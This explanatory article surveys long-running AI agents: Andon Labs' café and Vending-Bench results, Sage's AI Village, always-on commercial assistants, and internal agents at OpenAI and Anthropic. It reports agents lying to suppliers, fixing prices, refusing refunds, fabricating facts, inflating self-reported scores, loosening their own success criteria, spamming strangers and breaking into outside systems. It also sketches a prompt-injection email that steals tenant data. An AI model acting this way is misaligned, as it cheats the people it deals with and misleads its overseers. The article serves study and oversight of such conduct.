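Andon's café in Stockholm had a similar start. It opened in mid-April, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

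Some of the mistakes caused problems for the staff. A barista complained that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson replied that examining such problems was part of the experiment, and that the company would have intervened if Mona had set low wages. Willison objects that these experiments burden outsiders who never agreed to take part.

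The newest project, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gives agents even more freedom by having them invent online businesses and run them with real customers. In December 2026, eight of the businesses on display, including one for last-minute funeral programmes, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them, and none was in profit. On this evidence, Automaton's aim of paying for itself looks distant, although the businesses are very young.

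### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which came before the office shop, found that agents had trouble keeping up the job over runs of more than 20 million tokens, even though each part of it was simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. In one meltdown that Andon's founders like to recount, Claude reported the machine's fees as a cybercrime. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so running out of context doesn't seem to have caused them.

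The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends if the agent goes more than ten days in a row without being able to pay. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Drawing on its experience with real machines, Andon added suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

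GPT-6 Astra had the best score in September 2026, averaging $15,515. The table combines the leading results with what Andon Labs found when it read the transcripts, as reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the behavior comes from the Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete at one location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
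|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

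Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the reduced amounts. The prompt encourages ruthlessness by telling the agent that Andon will judge it "solely" on its bank balance. Yet cheating was not necessary for a high score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. However, Reece (2026) quotes an account of GPT-5.6 Sol also behaving badly, by persuading its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then selling its own for $2.14.

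All these scores are far below what is possible. Andon estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result.

The simulation leaves out most of what went wrong in the offices. Its customers don't chat with the agent all day, forge board documents or pose as staff. The simulation records deliveries in storage automatically, and the agent has no employees to manage. An agent that fixes prices faces no regulator, and one that ignores a refund request doesn't have to face the customer the next day. The final balance also excludes the cost of the model, which at list prices was $810 a run for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol.

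Models can also recognise the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports Andon's explanation. The model recalled the original paper and correctly suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of an exam. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it timid, in which case the score is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

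### Better tools or better models?

Anthropic attributes much of Claudius's improvement to tools and procedures. This explanation is convincing for particular errors. No model can factor in a cost price it hasn't been given, and an agent that collects payment before ordering can't lose money on a customer who never pays.

It is a much weaker explanation of the whole recovery, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staff during the same months. The customers, Anthropic's employees, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. At the end of August 2025, Andon already had a chief executive agent working above two other agents in one deployment, but no machine had made a meaningful profit. Sonnet 4.5 came out a month later, so the new model may account for a good part of the recovery, though the dates are only weak evidence.

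Vending-Bench 2 separates the two causes better, because every model gets the same tools. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so a better model can rescue a failing business without any change to its software. But newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and in May Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less.

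Anthropic could settle the question for the real shop only by testing Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, both with customers who were still trying to exploit the shop. The newsroom test came closest to this, but the reporters got free goods from the later set-up too.

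## AI Village: agents pursuing open-ended goals in public

Unlike the agents in Project Vend, which had one business to run, the agents in AI Village get a new goal most weeks, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter. They can pursue it almost anywhere on the internet while the public watches. The non-profit Sage has run the village since April 2025 through AI Digest, its website about what AI can do. The agents run on models from competing companies. Each has its own computer, and they talk to one another in a group chat.

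### How the village runs

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the idea of giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Sage began with four agents, two running on Claude models and two on OpenAI models, which worked for about two hours a day. By August 2026, 27 agents were working eight hours a day, as Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The village runs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Pacific time every weekday.

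Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, explains the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent's prompt contains the organisers' description of its situation and tools, the agent's own memory, and the latest events in the chat and on its computer. After each action, such as a mouse click, the agent gets a new prompt with a fresh screenshot.

After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what to keep, adds this note to the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, so some agents have notes going back many months. Agents still lose information, however. For example, an agent may leave out its Twitter account when shortening its memory and never use the account again.

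Each agent has a Linux computer on which it can install any program, a Google account with email, and a GitHub account. The organisers announce a goal in the chat and repeat it in the system prompt. They then usually send one to four messages a week, mostly to fix technical problems or clear up confusion. In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat. They helped agents that were stuck, sent agents on pointless errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025.

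### Two fundraisers

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. In 30 days the agents collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public.

The other agents contributed much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to set up donation pages at the same time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, nobody could work out why, and Sage replaced it on the twelfth day. The agents also wrote so many documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

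A year later, a new group of agents raised only $510 for Doctors Without Borders, although they ran on far better models and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. Most of the 2025 donations came from people following the agents' progress. By 2026 viewers could no longer join in, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

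The agents also promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents, which are unlikely to donate. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich notes that the agents were also hampered because they were no longer allowed to contact strangers. The agents spent much of their effort proving that donations would reach the charity, even though hardly anyone had seen the appeal.

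Sage runs the village to see how agents behave. The village cost about $10,000 a month to run in mid-2026, so neither campaign made sense as a way to raise money.

### From plans that were too big to plans that were too small

In September 2025 the agents had to design and run an experiment on human subjects. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, they planned one with 90 conditions, which would have needed a laboratory, funding and more than 200 participants. They recruited 39 people and then discovered they had never built the conditions into the study, so they had nothing to compare.

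The same article, from July 2026, describes newer agents making the opposite mistake. Sage asked five of them to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples) to be their leader. They picked a very small model because it was quick and cheap to train, and trained it on at most 89 examples. The resulting model posted a message in the chat but couldn't use any other tool. On the third day the organisers told the agents to use the most capable model available. They chose Kimi K2.6 and trained it on 22 examples.

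The new leader proposed a dashboard of village statistics, and the group built it in 20 hours over five days. The dashboard works and looks roughly correct, though it mistakenly counts Binksmith as one of the models. The agents could have voted the leader out at any time but never did, perhaps because it kept ordering them not to pause.

### What improved and what kept going wrong

By the end of 2025, 19 models had worked on 16 goals. Tekofsky found in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that later models stuck to their tasks longer and made things up less often. OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped its goal and worked on spreadsheets instead, and it hallucinated having a phone or a budget, but GPT-5.2 did neither. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 matches to its 8 in a chess tournament between the agents.

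However, pace is a poor measure of success. According to the organisers' tally in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Opus 4.5 finished three games in the tournament and lost them all, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished none. The only checkmates came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of working out their own moves.

Invented facts were the most damaging of the recurring failures because they spread between agents. While organising a public event in 2025, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents believed it, and the group wasted more than eight hours. They still held the event, and 23 people came to a San Francisco park to hear a story the agents had written.

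Agents can keep repeating a false claim once they have saved it to memory. In October 2025 the agents built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded this as "social proof" that the page was useful and noted that they should mention it in all future messages. By the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the page to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

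Sage tried to find out how often agents make things up on purpose. It reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Most of the false claims came without a stated intention, so a monitor looking for one would have missed them.

Duplicated work continued too. In December 2025 Binksmith was still telling the agents not to cluster on the same idea.

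The agents sometimes struggled badly with graphical interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It concluded that the system was broken and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". Its complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. Opus 4.5 was much better with a mouse, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images, avoided the problem by typing commands.

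### The Christmas emails

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave ten agents the new goal of carrying out as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The message contained no rule about contacting strangers.

The agents decided to send thank-you emails, and on Christmas Day Opus 4.5 sent one to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text standard UTF-8. Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It wrote the message over several short sessions, checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, declared the act complete and began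 looking for its next recipient.

The agents had replaced Binksmith's condition with an easier one. An act without a reply wasn't supposed to count, but they counted each email once they had carefully verified that it was sent. GPT-5.2 even told one educational charity "No reply needed". By Christmas Day their total had reached 157, according to AI Digest's account, which a Claude model wrote and which may contain errors. The account mentions one warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs.

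Anyone could watch the agents do this, but nobody had to approve their emails before they went out. Sage already knew that its agents wrote to strangers. In November, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had reported that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of which contained errors or fabrications. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

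Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He accused the industry of spending trillions on equipment nobody can recycle and damaging society, and he objected to its having a machine thank him for simple software. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people is not a kindness.

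Willison objected to the experiment itself because it let agents email people without human review. He thought AI Digest had missed this main problem in November by concentrating on the errors. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, although the company had no part in the project.

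Binksmith answered that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. On 26 December Sage told the agents, in their prompt and again in the chat, not to send unsolicited emails. They stopped at once and started preparing contributions to other people's software projects. About half an hour later Binksmith ruled out those contributions too, along with comments on GitHub. MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer two months later showed that this was a sensible precaution.

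Sage has since replaced the ban with an approval system. Before contacting people or posting on sites meant for humans, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text through a "request outreach approval" tool. The organisers approve a request only if the message would be substantially valuable to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents outside the village.

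This addresses most of Willison's objection, as long as the agents use the tool. If the organisers refuse a request, the agent only receives an instruction from the harness not to send the message. Willison pointed out that removing the agents' email accounts wouldn't be enough, because they could register for new ones in a browser. Sage could restrict which sites the agents can reach, as NemoClaw does, but that would prevent the agents from trying new services, which is much of what the project studies.

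### What public logs add to oversight

Within a day of Pike's complaint, Willison worked out how the email came about, using data that the village's website loads for every visitor. The logs showed that the organisers had set the goal and that the agent had picked Pike and written the message. Shambaugh had no such records of MJ Rathbun, so he could only estimate the odds that its operator had ordered the attack.

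Logs also allow outsiders to check an agent's claims. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 was assigned to build relationships with open-source maintainers. Its own "relationship quality" score rose from 35 to 98.2 in one afternoon. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) found no outside replies in the logs for those hours. The agent had counted seven comments as successes, but two other accounts had posted them before the agent wrote its own comment. The article is machine-written, so it is a weak source, but researchers with access to the logs can check it. The agent later lowered its score to about 30.

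The volume of the logs limits their use. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which Sage opened to approved researchers in 2026, contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use. At ten seconds a step, one person would need nearly 3,200 hours to read them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Binksmith admits that Sage itself misses a great deal. The daily summaries are shorter, but the models that write them have no access to what happened on the agents' computers. The dataset also leaves out the exact prompts, and the harness code isn't public.

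A record settles a dispute only if people or agents trust it. In one game, the agents had to find a secret saboteur among themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the message with its timestamp. Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and by the end of the day the group doubted its own records.

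Publishing everything also has a drawback for outsiders. The email to Pike included a notice that conversations with the agent appear online by default, so a person who answers an unwanted message may have their reply published. The logs, however complete, let Willison read about the email only after Pike had received it.

### Why the village can't rank models

Tekofsky calls the events in the village "existence proofs". One fundraiser shows that agents can raise money, and one invented contact list shows that a whole group of agents can believe in something that doesn't exist. Neither shows how often such events happen, or whether another model would have done better.

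The AI Village runs only one copy of each model, with one history, so observers can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from an accident in its notes. After Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded several interface errors in its memory, it expected the next misclick to be a system fault too. A copy without those notes might not have. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted some discussion threads to avoid because the agents in them were only talking to themselves. When it later shortened its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

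The conditions differ between agents as well. Gemini agents get extra instructions on how to click, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has no graphical interface at all. Sage usually puts the strongest models in one chat room and the rest in another, so weaker models work mostly with each other. Goals, working hours and tools have changed over time. Sage publishes a dated list of changes to the harness, which helps researchers avoid attributing a change in behavior to the model when a new prompt caused it.

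Sage has run a few side experiments that come closer to a fair comparison. It put a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. It also repeated a contest to complete as many games as possible, without letting the agents share information in the chat. In the original contest, the agents had copied one another's choice of games and scored higher as a result. When they couldn't share information, they stayed with the first game they found. When Sage gave a single agent one of the village's goals, the agent typically did about as well as the whole group.

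## Always-on assistants sold by large companies

Most long-running agents need somebody to maintain the software and the computer it runs on. During 2026 large companies began selling agents that run on the provider's own computers, so the agents keep working when the customer's laptop is off. OpenAI sells workspace agents to organisations, Google offers Gemini Spark to individuals, Microsoft is introducing Copilot Autopilot for office workers, and Anthropic hosts Managed Agents, a service on which developers build their own agents. Microsoft built its first product of this kind on OpenClaw, the open-source forerunner of these agents, according to Petri's *Microsoft Scout*.

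### Who can use them

Most of these products are still previews. OpenAI launched workspace agents as a research preview on 22 April, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT for Teams*. At launch, they were off for large organisations on the Enterprise plan until an administrator switched them on.

Google unveiled Spark at its I/O conference. In August, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* still described it as "an experimental feature in early development". People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria could not use it. In Australia, both Ultra and Pro subscribers can use Spark, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. According to the August instructions, customers would lose Spark if they gave up Ultra, so the required plan has either changed or differs between countries.

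In June, Microsoft (2026) gave the name "Autopilots" to always-on agents that have their own identity and act without a new prompt each time. The first, Scout, is a preview that Microsoft describes as a desktop application for Windows and macOS. Copilot Autopilot runs in the cloud. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that its private preview was due at the end of September. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) states that it began to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, on 17 November. Agent 365, a console for tracking and governing an organisation's agents, is the generally available part of the range. Microsoft (2026) released it on 1 May.

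Anthropic describes Managed Agents as a hosted service for long tasks but does not give its release stage. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists another Anthropic product, Routines, among nine always-on agents that companies launched or updated during the year, along with products from Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI. The summary describes the group as starting work on a schedule or trigger and acting inside the user's accounts. The table leaves out Routines because the summary gives no details of its approvals, logs or stop controls. "Not stated" means that the company documents discussed here do not include the information, though the company may provide it elsewhere.

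| | OpenAI workspace agents | Gemini Spark | Copilot Autopilot | Anthropic Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release stage | Research preview at launch | Experimental | Early-access customers | Not stated |
| What starts it | A person, a schedule, a Slack message or another program | A person, a set time or an event | Goals, routines and mentions in Teams | Not stated |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's cloud | Google's cloud; also the user's own browser | Microsoft's cloud; also company devices if an administrator allows it | Harness at Anthropic; sandboxes can be elsewhere |
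| Whose accounts it uses | Those of the person running it, or a shared account | The user's | Its own identity, with access to the organisation's apps | Accounts the customer connects |
| What it can send or spend | Messages and edits through connected apps; usage credits | Messages, purchases and web forms | Messages and web forms; usage-based charges | Whatever the connected tools allow; spending limits not stated |
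| What needs approval | By default, any action that changes something in an app | Sending, buying, changing data and submitting forms, among others | Submitting a form, in Microsoft's example; full list not stated | Not stated |
| Who can remove approvals | The person who builds the agent | Not stated | An administrator | Not stated |
| What is logged | Every run, app request and change to the agent | Steps taken and files used in each task | Sessions, spending and most-used tools; individual actions not stated | Every event in a session |
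| How to stop it | Administrators can suspend or delete it | A stop button, a pause for schedules and an off switch | Administrators control access; stop button not stated | Not stated |

### Whose account the agent uses

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways to connect an agent to an organisation's apps. Each user can sign in with their own account, or everyone can share one connection that belongs to the agent. Only the shared connection works in Slack, because the agent can't pause there for each person to sign in. If the builder has connected a personal mailbox, colleagues in the Slack channel may be able to read it or send mail from it through the agent. OpenAI recommends using a service account created for the agent, with only the access its job requires.

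When Spark works in the user's own Chrome browser, it can act as the user on every site where they are signed in, and with permission it can use saved passwords. It can also work in a remote browser on Google's computers, which lets the task continue after the user closes their laptop. If a site asks for a password there, Spark stops until the user takes over. The remote browser then keeps the sign-in cookies, so Spark may be able to use the site in later sessions without the user's help.

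Microsoft gives the agent its own identity. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes the arrangement through DocHelper, a related kind of autopilot that the developer Geert Baeke built to read documents. DocHelper has a mailbox, a Teams account, a place in the organisation chart and a human manager. It holds no passwords. A "blueprint", the template for all agents of its kind, obtains access for each one. The blueprint can request permissions, such as reading mail, but these take effect only after an administrator consents. Every agent made from the blueprint then gets the same basic permissions, so a careless decision could affect dozens of agents.

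Giving an agent a separate identity makes it easier to tell from the records whether an employee or the agent sent a message, and lets a company apply its normal access rules to the agent. However, Microsoft notes that Agent 365 "doesn't enforce runtime behavior". An access rule can keep an agent out of the payroll folder, but it won't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from sending a foolish one.

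### Asking first, and stopping

By default, an OpenAI agent has to ask before it sends, edits, posts or deletes anything through an app, which is much stricter than OpenClaw's default. The builder can change this to "Never ask" or set a different rule for particular actions. Builders can also add action constraints, which limit the requests an agent can make of an app. A builder might describe a rule in ordinary language, such as "only send email to addresses at our company", then review the version that the software generates.

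OpenAI points out that a constraint applies to what the agent requests, not to what the app returns. If a builder forbids searches for the word "confidential", a search for something else can still return an email containing that word.

Google says Spark is "designed to ask" before it sends messages, modifies the user's data, buys things or submits web forms, but doesn't promise that it always will. Google also warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline, and it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks at all.

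Microsoft lets an administrator decide whether an Autopilot's actions are approved automatically, according to *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). For Scout, Microsoft also sensibly applied a more restrictive permission policy to the heartbeat and scheduled jobs than to conversations with the user, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat ran with all the agent's tools. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot Autopilot has the same rule as Scout.

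Spark has several stop controls with different effects. The stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the web browsing. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, possibly by switching to the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user must press the stop button in Spark's own text box. A user in a hurry could easily press the wrong button and fail to stop the task, much as Summer Yue's stop messages failed to stop OpenClaw. Turning Spark off pauses its tasks and schedules, and turning it on again resumes them automatically. Ending the subscription also pauses the schedules, but tasks already in progress will finish.

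gdgtme's *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* reports that administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can suspend an agent. They can also unpublish or delete it, and export detailed logs that nobody can alter afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), 99% of events reach these logs in under 30 minutes. That is fast enough to investigate an incident the same morning, but someone watching the log would normally learn of a bad email only after the agent had sent it.

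Spending controls are coarser than the controls on sending. In April OpenAI had limits for a whole workspace and for groups of users, but no separate budget for each agent, so an agent stuck in a loop could use up credits that colleagues needed. Quickenden (2026) stresses in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* that Autopilot's usage is charged on top of the $30 Copilot licence. Heil (2026) reports in *Copilot Spending Policies* that Copilot Business, Microsoft's plan for smaller companies, has a default limit of 4,000 credits, or about $40, for each user. A company with 100 users that never changed the default could owe up to about $4,000 a month beyond its licences. It is unclear whether the same default applies to Autopilot.

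### How Managed Agents keeps its parts separate

Anthropic has published far more about how its service is built than about its approvals. In the first version, the harness, the sandbox and the session record shared one container, so if the container failed, the session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had gone offline. To find out, they would have had to open a shell in the container, which often held customer data, so in practice they could hardly debug the problem.

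Anthropic then separated the three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened, to which the software can add events but whose earlier entries it can't change. A turn of the agent loop now works roughly like this:

1. The harness fetches recent events from the session log, arranges them into a prompt and sends it to Claude.
2. Claude requests an action, such as running a script.
3. The harness sends the sandbox the name of the tool and its input, and receives text in return.
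4. The harness writes the events to the log, and the loop continues.

If the sandbox fails during the third step, the harness treats this like any other failed tool call and reports the error to Claude. Claude can retry, in which case the service builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe. Files stored only in the old sandbox are presumably lost, so an agent still has reason to save its work elsewhere.

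If the harness fails, a new one uses the session's identifier to fetch the log and resumes from the last event. The harness itself stores nothing that needs to survive the failure. Anthropic doesn't discuss whether the new harness might repeat an action that the old one took but hadn't yet recorded, as the stock-ordering agent could.

Because the service can replace a sandbox or a harness, killing either one may not stop the agent. An operator would need a way to end the session itself.

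Keeping the log outside the context window also preserves the full record after compaction, and the harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. Yue's instruction not to delete anything would have survived in the log, but the agent would still have had to look for it, or the harness would have had to put it back into the prompt.

Anthropic also moved the access tokens to where code in the sandbox couldn't reach them. Under the old design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the tokens, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving each token fewer permissions instead, but that would have relied on an assumption about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

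For most outside services, the tokens are now in a vault. When Claude uses a connected calendar, for example, its request goes to a proxy, an intermediary program that identifies the session, takes the right token from the vault and contacts the calendar. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the token. For code repositories, the service instead uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connects the token to git there, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain how it prevents generated code in the sandbox from reading git's settings.

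A vault protects a credential from theft but not from misuse, so it needs to be combined with an approval step or a limit on recipients.

The new design is also faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, even if it never ran any code. Now the harness can start immediately and request a sandbox only when Claude needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. Claude can also work with several sandboxes at once, and the failure of one no longer destroys the state of the others.

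### An inbox overnight

Suppose a small rental agency asks an agent to handle its email overnight. Three messages arrive. A tenant wants to move Thursday's inspection to Friday. A plumber sends a $180 invoice with a link to a payment page. The third looks like a rental enquiry but contains hidden instructions to forward the tenants' contact list to an outside address.

An OpenAI agent could check the inbox every hour. It could read all three messages without approval, but on the default settings it would need approval to answer the tenant, change the calendar or forward the contact list. If the agency set email to "Never ask" to avoid the wait, the agent could answer the tenant at 2 a.m., but it might also send the contact list to the attacker. Restricting recipients would help an agent that writes only to colleagues, but it would be of little use here because tenants have addresses with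 many different providers. The agency would do better to allow calendar changes without approval and keep requiring it for email.

Spark could start when the email arrived. It should ask before replying, moving the appointment, paying or forwarding the list, and it may require the owner to take over the browser to enter the card details. These pauses depend on Spark recognizing that an action needs one, and Google's warning about offline schedules applies to this situation.

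Autopilot would probably leave drafts for the morning. Quickenden describes a demonstration at Microsoft's Ignite conference in which an Autopilot prepared 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them for its user to edit. It would presumably fill in the form on the plumber's payment page and wait, as it does with an expense claim. Some of these pauses may disappear if the administrator has switched on automatic approval, but Microsoft hasn't specified which ones.

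An agent on Managed Agents would pause only where Anthropic or the agency's developer had built in a pause. The service's architecture would keep the attacker's hidden text from exposing the mailbox credential, but would not by itself stop the agent from forwarding the list.

With the cautious settings, the agent reads and drafts overnight but finishes little. The owner still has to answer the tenant at eight in the morning, though with a draft ready. This saves less time than the advertising suggests, and when the queue is long, people are again likely to approve requests without reading them. At half a minute each, Microsoft's 40 replies would take 20 minutes to review properly, and somebody late for a meeting would be tempted to send them all unchecked.

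### Independent experience

These products have had little independent testing so far. Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, tried Spark on tasks similar to those Google had demonstrated on stage. According to AI Directory's *Verge tests Google Gemini Spark 24/7 AI agent*, he found that it could be "shockingly good" at acting for him, but he doubted that it was worth the money and raised concerns about privacy. Google says on its website that Spark is "always under your direction" and checks before "major actions". This addresses the worry about losing control, but not the price or the personal information that Spark may share with websites while it works.

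One reporter's trial can't show how often Spark skips a confirmation or follows an injected instruction. Anthropic has published miss rates for the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. Similar figures for the approval systems of Spark, Autopilot and workspace agents would be far more informative than another successful demonstration.

Most of the earlier users of always-on agents whom Goldman interviewed in February wanted a person to remain involved. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors were independent and the agent never corrected any, 36% of 20-step jobs would finish without one. Newer models make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them, so this is a poor estimate for the products sold now. The accumulation of errors still explains why an agent can handle a single reply well and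 fail at a week-long negotiation.

Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning collection by email and confirm it through his doorbell camera, but he wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, had a client who wanted to automate all communication with investors. The agent drafted the emails well but couldn't detect when an investor was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send them. Better reasoning may not solve this, since the signs are often in a phone call or a meeting that the agent has no information about. Her experience supports holding drafts for a person to approve, at least for important messages.

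### Adoption figures and advertising

Companies tend to introduce these agents with very large usage figures for their existing products, which don't show how many people have the agents. In the announcement that Autopilot was reaching its first customers, Spataro wrote that Microsoft 365 gains 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages every week. An agent might work with this material, but Autopilot's rollout had begun only that day. Likewise, Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark* notes that billions of people use products such as Gmail and Google Docs. Spark connects to these products, but only paying subscribers in some countries can use it.

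None of the four companies appears to have published how many people regularly use its always-on agent. Even that number could be misleading, because an agent that runs every hour runs 168 times a week whether or not anybody reads the results. Better measures would be how many customers keep an agent after a few months and how many of its drafts they send unchanged.

Google advertises Spark as getting work done "even while you're sleeping", but tells users in its instructions that active supervision is the most important protection against risk. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* also promises agents that keep working while the user is away, though by default they wait for a person before changing anything in an app. Buyers can still give the agents research and drafting to do overnight, since these tasks need little approval. Sending messages and making payments are harder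 to leave to an agent. OpenAI advises organisations to agree how they will reverse mistakes and respond to incidents before they let agents write to outside systems.

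## Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic run internally

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing wrote to outside systems without permission, and some broke into them. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar break-ins. None of the agents was a commercial product, and most ran with fewer safeguards and less supervision than the versions customers use.

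### What the companies use internal agents for

Much of a modern model's training consists of agent runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a sandbox, software scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Before a model is released, evaluations use similar tasks to measure what it can do. Both companies also have agents write code and do research. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used an internal model, and Anthropic has its models look for weaknesses in the company's sandboxes.

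In their accounts, the companies don't say how many agents they run, but the number of transcripts Anthropic has searched gives some idea of the scale. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic describes searching about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other agent work. One job can produce several transcripts, so this is not a count of agents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so models have to do most of the monitoring at this scale.

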